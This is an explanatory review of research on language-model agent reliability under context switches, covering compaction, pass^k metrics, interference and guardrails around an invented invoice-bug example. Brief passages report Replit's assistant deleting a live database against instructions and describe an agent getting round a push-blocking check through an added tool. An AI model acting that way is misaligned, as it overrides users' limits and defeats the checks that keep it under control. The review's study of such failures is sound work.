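# How reliably language-model agents work when their task or setting changes, and which guardrails help

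## What a context switch is, and what it means for an agent to be reliable

A language-model agent is a program in which a large language model uses tools to do a job. It searches files, runs commands or fills in web forms, and reads the result of each action before choosing the next. The best-known agents write software; others answer customers' questions, do research or handle office work.

People usually interrupt an agent with a second job, send it back to the first, change their minds halfway, or pick the work up the next day in a new conversation. An agent that does well on single, uninterrupted jobs can do worse under these conditions, and it can break a rule it followed before the interruption. Most of the direct measurements date from 2026, and they depend a good deal on how researchers define a switch and success.

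In an invented example, a developer asks a coding assistant to fix a bug that prints the wrong date on invoices for customers abroad. She tells it never to push changes to the main branch, which means uploading them directly to the shared code that runs her company's product. She wants to review them on a separate branch first. Halfway through the fix, she asks for a report on three months of customer complaints, to be saved in the project's documentation folder. Then she sends the assistant back to the bug.

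### The agent loop

The model inside the assistant keeps nothing between calls. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls it a "stateless text-completion engine". Everything that looks like memory comes from the harness, the software around the model that builds its input, runs its tools and stores the history. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the sequence of steps in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

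First the harness assembles the context, which is everything the model receives as input: general instructions, the list of tools, a message on which folders and networks the agent may use, any standing instructions from the user, the current folder, and last the user's request. The model then produces either a message to the user or a request for a tool call, such as a search of the code for the word "invoice". The model cannot run the search itself, so the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the context, and sends the whole context back for the model to use in choosing its next step. The loop repeats until the model produces a message instead of a tool call, which may take hundreds of tool calls for a single request.

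Codex resends the full conversation history with every request. OpenAI's servers can skip recomputing the old part if the new history begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so the harness has a reason never to edit earlier messages. Bolin explains that if the permissions or the working folder change mid-conversation, Codex leaves the earlier message in place and adds a new one at the end. The context then contains both versions, and the model has to use the later one.

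Li, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Single-Turn*, a survey of research on long conversations with language models, write the arrangement as

$$\pi_\theta(r_t \mid h_t, z_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the model's response at turn $t$, $h_t$ the history up to that point, $z_t$ any extra material such as retrieved notes, and $\theta$ the model's internal parameters, which stay fixed during use. Nothing else enters. Whatever the assistant carries from the bug fix to the report and back has to be in the history or the notes, or in a file that a tool call can fetch.

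The history cannot grow indefinitely because each model has a context window, the maximum amount of text it can handle in one call. Before the window is full, the harness replaces older history with a shorter version, a process called compaction. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that most harnesses start compaction when the context reaches 90–95% of the window. The default is 90% in Inspect, the testing software from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Usually the harness prompts the model to summarise its work, then starts a fresh context from the summary. A milder method replaces only old tool results with a placeholder and keeps the rest of the conversation.

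Every summary leaves something out. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and drops redundant tool output; the harness then adds the five files the agent opened most recently. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes this process and warns that aggressive compaction can lose details whose importance only shows later. Salle and colleagues explain that the details most at risk are those that exist only in the conversation, such as an instruction the developer typed, whereas the agent can reread half-finished code from the disk. If the summary reads "fixing the invoice date, one test still fails", the agent can continue the bug fix but no longer has the rule about the main branch.

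A failure that follows compaction may have another cause. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) lists code that changed in the meantime, a tool that timed out, and an agent that ignored evidence still in its context. Separating these causes from compaction requires comparing runs that differ only in the compaction.

### Five kinds of change

When the developer asks for the report, she starts a new task. The history of the bug fix stays in the context, where most of it is useless for the report and some may be harmful. Carry-over occurs when material from one task wrongly influences work on another. For example, the assistant might cover only complaints about invoices because invoices fill the preceding hour of history. But the rule about the main branch still applies, because the report will be a file in the same project. A harness that hides everything about the bug fix would also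 hide this rule, because the developer gave it together with the bug.

When the assistant returns to the unfinished bug fix, it has to recover the state of the task. The edited files are where it left them. The conversation contains the reasons for the edits, the developer's remark that old invoices must keep their printed date, and the fact that one test still fails. An agent that does not recover this information has suffered state loss. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tests this situation with tasks from real software projects. Each task has its own copy of the code, which persists through the interruptions, so the tasks cannot overwrite each other's files, but the agent must recover the requirements and its progress from one shared conversation. Across the seven agents tested, interruptions reduced the share of tasks solved by an average of 11.5 percentage points.

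Starting a new task and returning to an old one are context switches in the strict sense, because the task changes while the agent keeps a shared history. The other three changes are similar and are often called context switches too.

Suppose that, instead of mentioning a report, the developer writes halfway through the fix that old invoices may change their date after all. The task is the same, but a requirement has changed. Her first instruction is now wrong, yet it remains in the history above the new one. When an agent returns to an unfinished task, the old requirement still holds and the agent should retrieve it, but after a revision the agent should follow the new requirement instead. A harness that restores the user's first message therefore helps with a return but does harm after a revision, unless it also restores the correction. Chang and colleagues distinguish their test from InterruptBench,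 in which users add, revise or retract goals while an agent navigates the web. The two tests measure different things.

Another kind of switch is a new session with stored memory. When the developer opens a new conversation the next morning, the agent no longer has the shared history, only the files and any notes the harness kept. Anthropic describes agents that write such notes to a file outside the context and read them back later, sometimes over many hours of work. This keeps much of the clutter out of the context, but a rule carries over to the new session only if a person or the agent wrote it down. An agent that takes over another agent's half-finished job faces much the same problem.

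In the last kind of change, the task stays the same but the setting changes: the domain, the tools, the wording of requests, the rules in force, or whether the system is live or a test copy. Say the company moves its code to a new host, where the shared version is called "trunk". The developer's purpose has not changed, but no branch is called "main" any more, so an agent that follows the rule literally will push to trunk. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) test agents on smaller changes of this sort. They rename a tool's inputs, reorder the fields in its output, or ask for "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription", and check whether the agent still succeeds. An agent can fail such a test on the first message of a clean session, before it has done any other task.

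In real work, these five changes occur in combination. The developer may return to the bug the next morning, in a new session, with one requirement changed. If the assistant then pushes to the main branch, its log shows that it broke the rule but may not show which change was responsible. Researchers run experiments that vary one thing at a time to isolate the cause.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

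Capability is whether an agent can do a task at all. Reliability is how consistently it succeeds, and stays within its rules, over repeated runs and under changed conditions. A capable agent can be unreliable because the model picks its words partly at random, so the same request can lead to different actions. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an average success rate doesn't distinguish an agent that always fails on the same tasks from one that fails at the same rate at random. A developer can keep the difficult tasks for herself if she uses the first agent, but she has to check everything the second one does. The twelve metrics that Rabanser and colleagues propose cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, whether the agent's confidence predicts its failures, and how bad those failures are.

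Two simpler measures are in wide use. The first, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of $k$ runs succeeds. It suits a programmer who can generate several solutions and keep whichever passes the tests. The second, pass^k, is the chance that all $k$ runs succeed. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced it for customer service, where each customer gets one attempt. If every run has the same chance $p$ of success and the runs are independent, then

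$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass}^k = p^k.$$

An agent that succeeds in 90% of runs has a $0.9^8$, or about 43%, chance of succeeding eight times in a row, and a 99.999999% chance of succeeding at least once in eight runs.

Nobody knows $p$ in advance, so researchers run each task $n$ times, count the $c$ successes and estimate pass^k as

$$\binom{c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

averaged over all tasks. The formula gives the share of all possible sets of $k$ runs, drawn from the $n$, in which every run succeeded. For a single task it is a jumpy figure. Nine successes in ten runs give 9/45, or 20%, as the estimate for eight in a row, while ten in ten give 100%. The estimate comes out right at 43% only as an average over many repetitions, which is one reason to distrust a pass^8 that rests on a handful of tasks.

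The 43% also rests on assumptions that seldom hold, one of which is that all tasks are equally difficult. If an agent always solves nine tasks out of ten and never solves the tenth, its average and its pass^8 are both 90%. In tests by Yao and colleagues, GPT-4o, a leading model in 2024, solved about 61% of retail tasks in a single run and had a pass^8 of about 25%. If every task had carried the same 61% chance of success and the runs had been independent, its pass^8 would have been about 2%.

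Runs of the same task may also depend on each other because they share machines. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports a gap of 6 percentage points on one coding benchmark between the tightest and the most generous limits on computing resources, with the same model and harness. Anthropic also noticed that success rates varied with the time of day, probably because of server traffic, though it did not measure this effect. Runs under the same server conditions tend to succeed or fail together, so long streaks of successes or failures are more common than the formulas predict. This makes pass^k higher than $p^k$ and pass@k lower than its formula gives.

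If a developer gives the assistant eight jobs in a row in one long session, material from the first job stays in the context for all the others, so the chance of success may be lower on the eighth job than on the first. Benchmarks generally avoid this by starting each run afresh. Chang and colleagues begin every run with clean files and an empty conversation, and put the interruptions inside the run. A pass^8 score from eight fresh starts therefore doesn't predict how reliably an agent will complete eight jobs in one conversation.

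Pass^k may also miss broken rules. Yao and colleagues score a run by the final state of a database and the information the customer received. They acknowledge that an agent could violate the shop's policy by returning goods without asking the customer to confirm, and still pass. In the invented case, eight correct bug fixes would give a perfect pass^8 score even if the assistant had pushed one of them straight to the main branch.

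A model's success rate also depends on the harness it runs in. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a benchmark of 50 programming tasks on which Claude Opus 4.5 scored 2% in one harness and 12% in another. The difference is between one task and six, and the two set-ups may not have used equal computing power, so the sixfold ratio deserves little weight. The dependence on the harness still matters, because changing the harness is one of the few ways the user of a finished model can affect its reliability.

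### Scaffolding and guardrails

Scaffolding is the part of the harness that helps the agent do its task, such as memory, a filter that selects the relevant history, or subagents (helper agents that each have their own context). A guardrail is a check or limit on what the agent may output or do, and it applies whatever the model generates. Many writers use "scaffold" for the entire harness, which blurs the distinction between the two.

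Gertler and colleagues similarly sort the components of a harness by whether they determine what the agent can do, what it may do, or how the harness checks and sustains its work. Standing written instructions fall in the first group. However strictly they are worded, they are only text for the model to read, so a mandatory check needs something outside the model's discretion. *What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness as software around a model with at least one control that does not depend on the model's obedience. In τ-bench, software enforces some of the airline's and the shop's rules, while others are only written down. The booking software rejects a payment method that is not in the customer's profile, but the baggage allowance appears only in the policy document, and the agent enters the number of bags to charge for.

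Suppose the developer moves the rule about the main branch from the conversation into a settings file, and the harness copies it into the context at the start of every session and after every compaction. The rule is now pinned, and in this form it is scaffolding. The agent no longer has to recover it after the report, and a careless summary can no longer delete it. But the model can still produce a command that pushes to main, and the harness will run it. In an incident that Rabanser and colleagues cite, Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions that forbade it.

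The harness can also use the same line of the settings file to check each command before running it and refuse any push to the main branch. This makes the pinned rule a guardrail too, because the refusal works even when the rule has dropped out of the context. Without this check, one lapse by the model is enough to release unreviewed code to customers. Keeping the rule in the context still helps, because an assistant that can't see why its pushes are refused may use its remaining calls looking for another way to push.

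Such a check covers only the actions that pass through it. Bolin notes that the restrictions in Codex apply to the built-in tool for running commands, while tools that the user adds from outside have to enforce their own limits. If the developer has also connected the assistant to her code host through an added tool, the assistant can still change the main branch through that tool, even if the harness refuses every forbidden push on the command line.

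## Theories of why earlier work disturbs later work

Researchers offer four explanations for why an assistant might make a forbidden push more often after writing a report than before it. The model may mistake which task it is doing, old information may interfere with new, the agent's own errors may make further errors more likely, or compaction may delete something the agent needs. Most of this theory describes simpler situations than an agent leaving a job and coming back to it. Applying it to context switches takes extra assumptions, several of which don't hold for real agents.

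### Mistaking the task

A language model can pick up a task from examples alone. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 continues "Marie Curie was" with "Polish". *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to explain this as Bayesian inference, according to the survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023). In its theory, each training document keeps to one hidden subject, and training teaches the model to infer that subject from the text so far because doing so helps it predict the next word. The model would then infer the task from a list of examples in the same way.

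For a history $h$, an answer $y$ and a set of possible tasks $\tau$, the theory gives

$$p(y \mid h) = \sum_{\tau} p(y \mid h, \tau)\, p(\tau \mid h).$$

The model blends the answers it would give under each task, weighting each by how probable that task is given the history. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time under the correct task and 30% of the time under the wrong one, and gives the wrong task a weight of 0.2. Its accuracy is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. The switch has lowered its accuracy by 12 percentage points, although the model is as good at the new task as before.

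Xie and colleagues prove that the weight on a wrong task $\theta$ shrinks towards zero as examples of the right task $\theta^*$ accumulate, if

$$\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathrm{KL}_j(\theta^* \,\|\, \theta) > \epsilon_{\text{start}}^{\theta} + \epsilon_{\text{delim}}^{\theta}.$$

The left side adds up how much the two tasks' predictions differ over the $k$ tokens of one example. The right side measures how much error the unnatural joins between examples can introduce. Each example therefore has to provide enough information about the task to outweigh that error.

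The proof covers prompts with a single task. To extend it to a switch, suppose that the model still treats the prompt as having a single task, starts with even odds, and doubles the odds of a task with each example of it. Six examples of the old task followed by eight of the new one leave odds of four to one for the new task, which gives the old task the weight of 0.2 used above. Two more examples of the new task raise the odds to sixteen to one and the accuracy to about 86%. A clear instruction could shift the odds as much as many examples.

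If this explanation is right, errors after a switch should look like answers to the old task and become rarer as the agent does more work on the new one.

The theory's weak point is its assumption of a single task. A model trained on many conversations that change subject could learn to discount everything before a clear boundary, and the same formula would then predict almost no harm. Nobody outside the laboratories knows what a commercial model has learned to expect when the subject changes, so the theory is easier to fit to a result afterwards than to refute. The blend also assumes that the model samples its answers, whereas Xie and colleagues analyse a model that always gives the most probable answer. On a yes-or-no question with the same probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, such a model answers correctly until the weight on the wrong task passes two thirds, and incorrectly after that.

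The supporting experiments used small models and artificial text. *AutoElicit* (2024) cites evidence that large models violate the martingale property, which requires that a learner's forecasts not drift in a predictable direction. Any Bayesian learner must satisfy this property when the order of the data carries no information, so the formula is at best an approximation of what large models do.

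### Old information that competes with new

When the developer changes her mind about the dates on old invoices, the history contains two requirements for the same thing. Psychologists use the term proactive interference when older memories make newer ones harder to recall. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) tested language models for this effect. The models received a stream of new entries for 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "tools", and then had to give the latest entry in each. As the number of updates per category rose from 3 to 400, accuracy fell roughly linearly with the logarithm of that number. Until the number of updates became very high, the wrong answers were mostly earlier entries from the right category.

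A simple model of attention shows how this could happen. Attention is the mechanism by which a language model weighs earlier positions in its context when it produces the next word. Guo, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Changes*, analyse a one-layer model in which the chance of copying a value equals the attention on it. If the current value has attention score $s_c$ and the $k$ old values have scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$, then

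$$\frac{P(\text{current})}{P(\text{any old value})} = \frac{e^{s_c/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{s_j/T}},$$

where $T$ sets how sharply attention favours high scores. Say the current value gets three times the attention of each old one. It wins 75% of the time against one old value, 50% against three and 25% against nine, although nothing has erased it or lowered its score. Unrelated text also takes a share of the attention. That is dilution, and it weakens the current value without offering a rival answer.

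Old values of a variable left in the prompt seem to matter much more than the prompt's length. Guo and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, prompts of equal length with and without repeated updates. The model was nearly perfect without updates, and in 331 of its 333 failures with updates, it gave an old value of the right variable. Even when it answered with an old value, its internal state still contained the current one, to which a simple classifier reading that state assigned an average probability of 85%. Shifting attention from old values to the current one corrected 395 of 467 such errors in Llama-3.1-8B, though a cruder version corrected only 13 of 491 in Qwen2.5-14B. These results are evidence about the cause of the errors, but the method is not a ready-made fix for agents because it needs a program that has already found the right answer.

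Telling the model to disregard earlier entries helped little in Wang and Sun's tests. It raised accuracy by less than 10 percentage points at 100 updates, and errors then clustered around the instruction. Inserting a fake exchange worked better. This consisted of a question about the current entries, an invented reply, and a new request that introduced the remaining updates. With it, Gemini 2.0 Flash did as well at 150 updates as it otherwise did at 30 to 45. Task inference could explain this too, since a finished exchange is evidence that the old task is over, but it does not easily explain why simply announcing a new session had little effect.

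Follow-up work suggests the effect is less universal. In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) found that average recall of the latest value across 39 models fell from 94% to 3% as the number of values per category rose from 3 to 300. However, Claude 4.5 Opus recalled the latest value nearly as well as the first, scoring 170 for the latest and 178 for the first out of about 188. OpenAI's older reasoning model o1 scored 22 for the latest and 186 for the first. Wang and Sun found that larger models resist interference better, while Chattaraj and Raj found no significant relation between model size and resistance.

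Newer models still fail when the updates form a complicated chain. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 warehouse or software-release operations and asked models for the current state. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, with nine of its responses cut off at the length limit. Both answered all 40 correctly when given only the current state. The history lowered their scores, but interference may not be the reason, because working out the state from the log takes a long chain of steps, and a mistake at any step can make the answer wrong.

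If interference is the cause, an hour spent on customer complaints should barely affect the invoice fix, while several revisions of the date rule should hurt it. The explanation would be wrong if an unrelated interruption did as much harm as revisions of the same total length. Real agents can sometimes avoid interference by rereading the current value from a file, but these tests did not allow that.

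### The agent's own errors

An agent that fails and tries again usually keeps the failed attempt in its context. Yang (2026), in *Why Retrying Fails*, models a job as $T$ steps that must all succeed. On the first attempt, each step fails with probability $\varepsilon_0$. After a failed attempt, the rate rises to $\varepsilon_1$ and stays there. A first attempt therefore succeeds with probability $p_0 = (1-\varepsilon_0)^T$ and each later one with $p_1 = (1-\varepsilon_1)^T$. The chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is

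$$P_{\text{same context}} = 1-(1-p_0)(1-p_1)^{K-1}, \qquad P_{\text{clean start}} = 1-(1-p_0)^K.$$

Starting clean always does better if $p_1$ is smaller than $p_0$, but this follows from the assumption, not from evidence, and the size of the advantage has to be estimated from data. Yang uses results from Verdent, a coding agent that solved 76.1% of the tasks in a set of real software bugs on the first attempt and 81.2% within three. Three independent attempts would be expected to solve 98.6%. Setting $p_1$ to 0.113 reproduces the 81.2%. For a job of eight steps, this means the error rate per step rises from 3.4% to 23.9% after a failure.

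This is weak evidence, because a model with one adjustable number can always be made to fit one data point. Varying task difficulty explains the gap just as well. An agent that always solves 69.3% of tasks, solves another 13.6% half the time and never solves the rest would also score 76.1% on one attempt and 81.2% on three, with no contamination. Yang's own comparison cases also support this explanation. USEagent, another coding agent, made five fresh attempts per task and solved 49.5% of tasks, but would have solved 86.7% if the attempts were independent. That gap is twice as large as Verdent's, even though no failed attempts were in the context. Yang also derives an ideal number of steps per attempt, but the derivation swaps the probabilities of success and failure and finds a maximum instead of the required minimum, so the formula is unsafe to use.

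*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea more directly by planting errors. At each turn, a model looked up a number in a list and added it to a running total. The researchers rewrote the history to make a chosen share of the earlier totals wrong, then scored each new turn by whether the model added the right amount to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. Accuracy at turn 100 fell as the share of planted errors rose. It was lower than at the start even with an error-free history, so length alone did some harm. Larger models were no less sensitive to the planted errors, but models that reason before they answer were largely unaffected. Earlier errors may therefore do much less harm in agents built on current reasoning models.

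Recovering from an early error may also help an agent later. In *When to Intervene?* (2026), agents that had recovered from one error recovered from 76.0% of later errors of the same type, compared with 47.5% of errors of a different type. Some types of error may be easier to recover from, so the comparison doesn't prove that the agents learned from experience. Recovery seems to need outside information, such as a failed test. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, reports that models asked to correct their own reasoning without feedback do not reliably improve and sometimes get worse.

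A clean start has drawbacks that the formula leaves out. The agent no longer knows what it tried, and any file that the failed attempt deleted is still missing. *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves matching checkpoints of the context and the agent's working environment. After a failure, the agent returns to an earlier checkpoint with information from the failed attempt. This led to higher success rates than the alternatives tested, across several models and harnesses.

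If errors in the history cause the later failures, replacing them with correct steps of the same length should restore accuracy, and an interruption after flawless work should do little harm. If an agent did just as badly after a flawless history, its failures would need another explanation.

### What a summary cannot keep

Compaction may solve all of these problems by removing the history, but it creates a new one if it removes the wrong part. *Context Compaction Theory* (Tirmazi, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) describes compaction as a game. An adversary fixes the contents of the history, the compaction method reduces them to a limited size, and a question arrives only afterwards. In the selection game, the method can only keep or drop whole items, as a harness does when it deletes old tool results. In the generation game, it can write any text of the permitted length, such as a summary.

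The generation game is the same as one-way communication, a well-studied problem in computer science. Alice knows the whole history but not the question. She sends a single message to Bob, who must answer the question using only that message. The problem's one-way communication complexity is the length of the shortest message that keeps Bob's error below a given level. Tirmazi and colleagues prove that this equals the length of the smallest sufficient summary. The two are equal because Alice's rule for writing the message is also a rule for writing summaries, and Bob's rule for answering from the message is also a rule for answering from a summary. Known lower limits on message length therefore apply to every summary, however good the model that writes it.

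Suppose a project uses some of four possible software packages, and someone may later ask about any one of them. There are 16 possible combinations, but a three-bit summary can take only eight forms, so at least two combinations must share a summary. An agent relying on that summary will give the same answer for both when asked about a package on which they differ, and one of those answers will be wrong. Four bits are enough to record a yes or no for each package. Selection needs more bits here because each package name takes two, so keeping all four names takes eight.

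For larger projects, recording which $N$ of $U$ possible packages are in use takes at least $N \log_2(U/N)$ bits. For 100 packages out of a million, that is about 1,330 bits, compared with 2,000 for a plain list of identifiers. A summary can hardly shorten such a list, but the whole list takes up very little of a context window. The rule about the main branch is even shorter, so lack of space is seldom the reason a summary drops a rule like that.

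The space available in a summary does matter for bulky records. Tirmazi and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a list of 15,000 web addresses, compacted it with Anthropic's compaction service, and asked whether particular addresses had been on the list. The compaction prompt said that only such questions would follow. The summaries came to about 14,000 bits, and the model was wrong on 50.5% to 55.5% of questions in three runs, no better than guessing. With the full list in context, it was wrong on 2%. By their formula, even the best possible summary of that size would err on about 26%. The remaining errors arose because the model described the list in general terms instead of encoding its entries. The test covered one service and one unusual kind of question, so the error rates are a poor guide to ordinary coding sessions.

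The theory covers a single compaction and a question that doesn't depend on the summary. Real agents compact repeatedly, and summarizing a previous summary can only lose more information. Their next question also often comes from the summary, a case the theorem does not cover. For example, an agent that reads "one test still fails" needs to know which test. Many harnesses also keep the full transcript on disk, and an agent that can search it is like a Bob who can write back to Alice. The limit on the summary no longer limits such an agent, as long as something in the context prompts it to search.

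If compaction causes the failures, they should occur mostly when the summary omits a fact the agent needs, and restoring that fact should prevent them. If the agent fails just as often when the summary includes the fact, the failures have another cause.

### How to tell the explanations apart

Deleting the agent's history is the most revealing test of these explanations. If task inference, interference or earlier errors disturb later work, an agent given an empty context and a complete statement of the new task should do as well as one that did no earlier work. If lost information is the cause, deleting the history is the most severe form of compaction, and only restoring the right state will help. The result is harder to interpret when the agent returns to an unfinished task, because an agent with an empty context lacks its earlier decisions whichever explanation is correct.

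Many practical remedies both clear the history and add an accurate note of the task's state. All four explanations predict that the combination will help, so its success cannot show which is right. Researchers have to test each half separately, for instance by comparing a harness that hides other tasks' history with one that only adds stored notes.

To distinguish task inference, interference and contamination, an experiment must give agents histories of equal length but different content. One agent could get a coherent but unrelated task, a second a series of revisions to the current requirement, a third a failed attempt at the current task, and a fourth the same attempt with its errors corrected. If interference is the cause, the revisions should do the most harm. If contamination is the cause, the uncorrected errors should do the most harm. If task inference is the cause, the unrelated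 task should do harm when the boundary between it and the current task is unclear, and the agent's mistakes should resemble answers to the unrelated task.

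## Conversation experiments in which the user changes the task

In a plain chat, a model has no files to reread and no commands to run, so an earlier task can affect a later one only through the conversation. This makes chats the simplest place to measure such carry-over. Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024) first tried to define and measure it in *LLM Task Interference*. The models they tested are now obsolete, but later researchers have built on their definition.

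### An unrelated question after six finished ones

Let $h$ be a history of completed exchanges on one task, $u$ a new question on a different task, and $r$ the model's answer. Gupta and colleagues' ideal is

$$r \perp h \mid u,$$

which means that, given the new question, the answer does not depend on the earlier conversation. This is a fair demand for unrelated quiz questions. It is too strict for the developer with the invoice bug, whose ban on pushing to the main branch should outlast the change of subject.

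To measure how far a model falls short, they take the answer $r^*$ that it finds most probable when it sees the question alone, and compute

$$\tau = \mathbb{E}\left[\log \frac{P(r^* \mid u)}{P(r^* \mid u, h)}\right],$$

averaged over questions and histories. If the answer has a probability of 0.8 without the history and 0.2 with it, the log ratio is about 1.4. A value of zero means that the history made no difference, and a negative value means that it made the model more confident in its original answer.

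Because $\tau$ needs no answer key, a company could compute it on live conversations. But it registers any change, including a wrong answer that becomes right. The largest value Gupta and colleagues report for algebra questions is 31.5, for Llama-2-7B after six other algebra questions. The task had not switched in that case, and accuracy hardly changed. They could not compute $\tau$ for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because OpenAI keeps those models closed.

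For the experiment they used five datasets: news articles to summarise, questions about tweets, film reviews to label as positive or negative, and multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra and on human ageing. From these they made 15 switches. In the main results, each history held six exchanges with the correct answers filled in, so that the model's own mistakes could not contaminate it. The model then got one question from another dataset. Its accuracy changed as follows when algebra came after summarisation:

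| Model | Accuracy without history | Relative change after the switch | Questions lost, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.6% | −7.6% ± 4.5 | about 4 |
| GPT-3.5 | 31.3% | −10.4% ± 11.3 | about 3 |
| Llama-2-7B | 28.3% | −19.3% ± 1.2 | about 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 21.2% | −22.6% ± 7.3 | about 5 |

The percentages look more alarming than the last column, which is calculated from them. Each question had four options, so guessing would score 25%, and only GPT-4 did clearly better than that. The other three models had little accuracy above chance to lose after a switch. Some of the loss may also come from formatting failures, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B more often failed to give their multiple-choice answers in the required format after a switch.

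An appendix to the same paper gives smaller changes for the same four cases: 0% for GPT-4, −3.1% for GPT-3.5, −10.7% for Llama-2-7B and −19.0% for Mistral-7B. Gupta and colleagues don't explain the discrepancy. GPT-4's loss on algebra after film reviews is better supported because it appears in both sets of results, as 9.2% and 13.1%.

Other switches improved accuracy. Mistral-7B did 12.2% better on algebra after film reviews, with an error range of 5.6 points either way. The tests that ended with film reviews used over a thousand questions, and starting accuracies were 87% to 92%. Eleven of the twelve switches to film reviews changed accuracy by less than 3%. The exception was Llama-2-7B, which lost 5.3% after algebra.

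Gupta and colleagues found no consistent pattern to explain which task switches hurt performance. They first examined the length of the responses in the conversation history. On algebra, both small models lost more performance after shorter responses, without exception, but this pattern disappeared on film reviews, and four history tasks are too few to show whether length matters. They then asked four chatbots to rank the tasks by similarity. All four ranked film reviews furthest from algebra, yet film reviews were the history that helped Mistral-7B. Task distance correlated weakly at best with the change in performance, and the same switch could help one model and harm another.

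The researchers also replaced the history with random conversations. Accuracy on film reviews stayed the same, which suggests that unrelated text alone does no harm there. But Llama-2-7B did noticeably worse on algebra after random conversations too. The paper concludes that the change of task causes most of the losses, but this result doesn't support that for algebra.

The size of any such effect depends on the baseline. Gupta and colleagues compare a switched history with no history. *Multimodal Task Interference* (2026), a follow-up on models that handle images as well as text, compares it with a history of the same task, so its measure of harm includes the lost benefit of relevant examples. Mistral-7B's accuracy on algebra was 12.2% higher after film reviews than with no history, and 32.9% higher after other algebra questions. The switch from film reviews to algebra is therefore a 12%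 gain against the first baseline but a loss of about 16% against the second.

### Recognising a change of topic

A model is unlikely to set old material aside if it doesn't notice that the subject has changed. Sinha, Steck and colleagues (2026) tested whether models notice by splicing conversations together in *Beyond Continuity*. They took the first two to four user messages of one conversation, with the replies, and continued with the opening of another. The first message from the second conversation counts as a pivot, and every other message counts as a refinement of the current topic. About two thirds of the spliced conversations came from question-and-answer sessions about Wikipedia articles, and the rest came from chats between people playing invented personas.

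At each user message, the model had to produce a short answer, a label (pivot or refine) and a list of the earlier messages relevant to the current one. At a pivot the correct list is empty, because everything earlier comes from an unrelated conversation. The over-carry rate is the share of pivots at which the model lists anything:

$$\text{OC} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{I}|}\sum_{t \in \mathcal{I}} \mathbf{1}\{|\hat{G}_t| > 0\},$$

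where $\mathcal{I}$ is the set of pivots and $\hat{G}_t$ the model's list at message $t$. One stale message counts as much as ten. For the labels, the table gives the F1 score, which combines the share of real pivots that the model catches with the share of its pivot labels that are right. A perfect score is 1.

| Model | F1, Wikipedia | Over-carry, Wikipedia | F1, personas | Over-carry, personas |
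|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 0.97 | 0.3% | 0.76 | 31% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.94 | 0.6% | 0.70 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.87 | 0.4% | 0.71 | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.2% | 0.62 | 4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 45% | 0.81 | 100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.37 | 3% | 0.50 | 20% |
| Phi-4 | 0.37 | 0.2% | 0.49 | 25% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.62 | 88% | 0.55 | 95% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.55 | 78% | 0.63 | 96% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.21 | 76% | 0.30 | 99% |

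The last five are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. On the Wikipedia sessions, o3 caught nearly every pivot and almost never listed a stale message, while Llama, Gemma and Mistral listed stale messages at more than three quarters of pivots. Sinha and colleagues credit reasoning for the difference, but their table makes that doubtful. GPT-4o doesn't reason before it answers, yet it matched o3's over-carry rate on Wikipedia and did much better on personas. The open-weight models are also much smaller than the leading commercial ones are thought to be, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size from those of training.

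Phi-4's low over-carry rate may not be a success either. A model that always returned an empty list would score a perfect 0%, and the study doesn't measure how often a model drops messages it needs. Phi-4 also scored only 0.73 on refinements. Since pivots were rare, it must have mistaken many ordinary follow-up questions for pivots to score that low.

On the persona chats, GPT-4o mini had the best F1 score of the ten models, yet it listed earlier messages as relevant at every pivot, including those it had labelled correctly. Mistral 7B was similarly inconsistent on Wikipedia. Judging by its scores, it labelled about nine in ten messages as pivots, yet it still listed earlier messages as relevant at 76% of the real ones.

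This is possible because the label and the list are separate outputs, and nothing forces them to agree. The model has to compare a message with the previous topic to label it, and identify the relevant earlier messages to fill in the list. Some of the over-carry may come from the prompt, which shows a list with a number already in it and has no instruction to leave the list empty for a pivot. Sinha and colleagues suggest that software could empty the list whenever the label is "pivot". This would remove most of the errors with GPT-4o mini, but with Phi-4 it would delete context that many follow-up questions need.

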